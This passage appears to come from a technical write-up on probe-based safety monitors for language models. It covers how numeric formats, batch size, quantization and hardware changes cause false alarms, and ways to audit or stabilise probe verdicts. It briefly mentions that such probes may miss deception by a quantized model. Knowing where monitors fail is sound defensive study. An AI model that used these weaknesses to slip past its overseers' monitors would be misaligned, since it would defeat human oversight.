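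Batch invariance does little to reduce false alarms, because the flips it prevents nearly cancel out, and a new chip or set of kernels would still change the activations. Its main benefit is that it lets staff reproduce an alarm.

Running the model in fp32 has a similar benefit. No verdict changed when Khatri varied the batch size in that format. The activations sometimes differed, but during generation the difference was typically less than a millionth of their length. However, the weights take up twice as much memory in fp32 as in a 16-bit format, about 32 gigabytes instead of 16 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

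This makes fp32 more practical for audits than for serving users. Staff should score the saved conversation, not a newly generated answer. Even then, the fp32 score won't exactly match the bf16 score that raised the alarm. In Khatri's tests, about one in 850 verdicts on prompts differed between the two formats, so staff shouldn't treat a score just below the threshold as proof that the original alarm was a mistake.

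Operators could also do this routinely by probing each finished answer in a fixed configuration, as Khatri suggests. The extra pass should be fairly cheap, since Gond and colleagues put its cost per token at one to two orders of magnitude below that of generation. But the operator would have to wait for at least part of the answer before checking it, which is a problem for a monitor that must stop harmful text as it appears.

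No published trial seems to have measured how many false alarms this would prevent. It would probably prevent few of those caused by changes in batch size, because nearly all the flips Khatri found late in the generated text occurred where the text had changed.

It should help more after quantization or a move to new hardware, when the activations may shift in a consistent direction. The operator could keep a copy of the original model, in its original configuration, just for the monitor. The frozen probe would then read activations like those it was trained on, and its old threshold would still apply as long as the new stack's answers resembled the old ones. However, the operator would have to pay to run a second model and would lose some of the benefit of using a probe. The copy's activations show how the original model represents the text, which may be enough to recognise a harmful request.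 They may be less useful for detecting deception, because the quantized model that wrote the answer could have computed something different.
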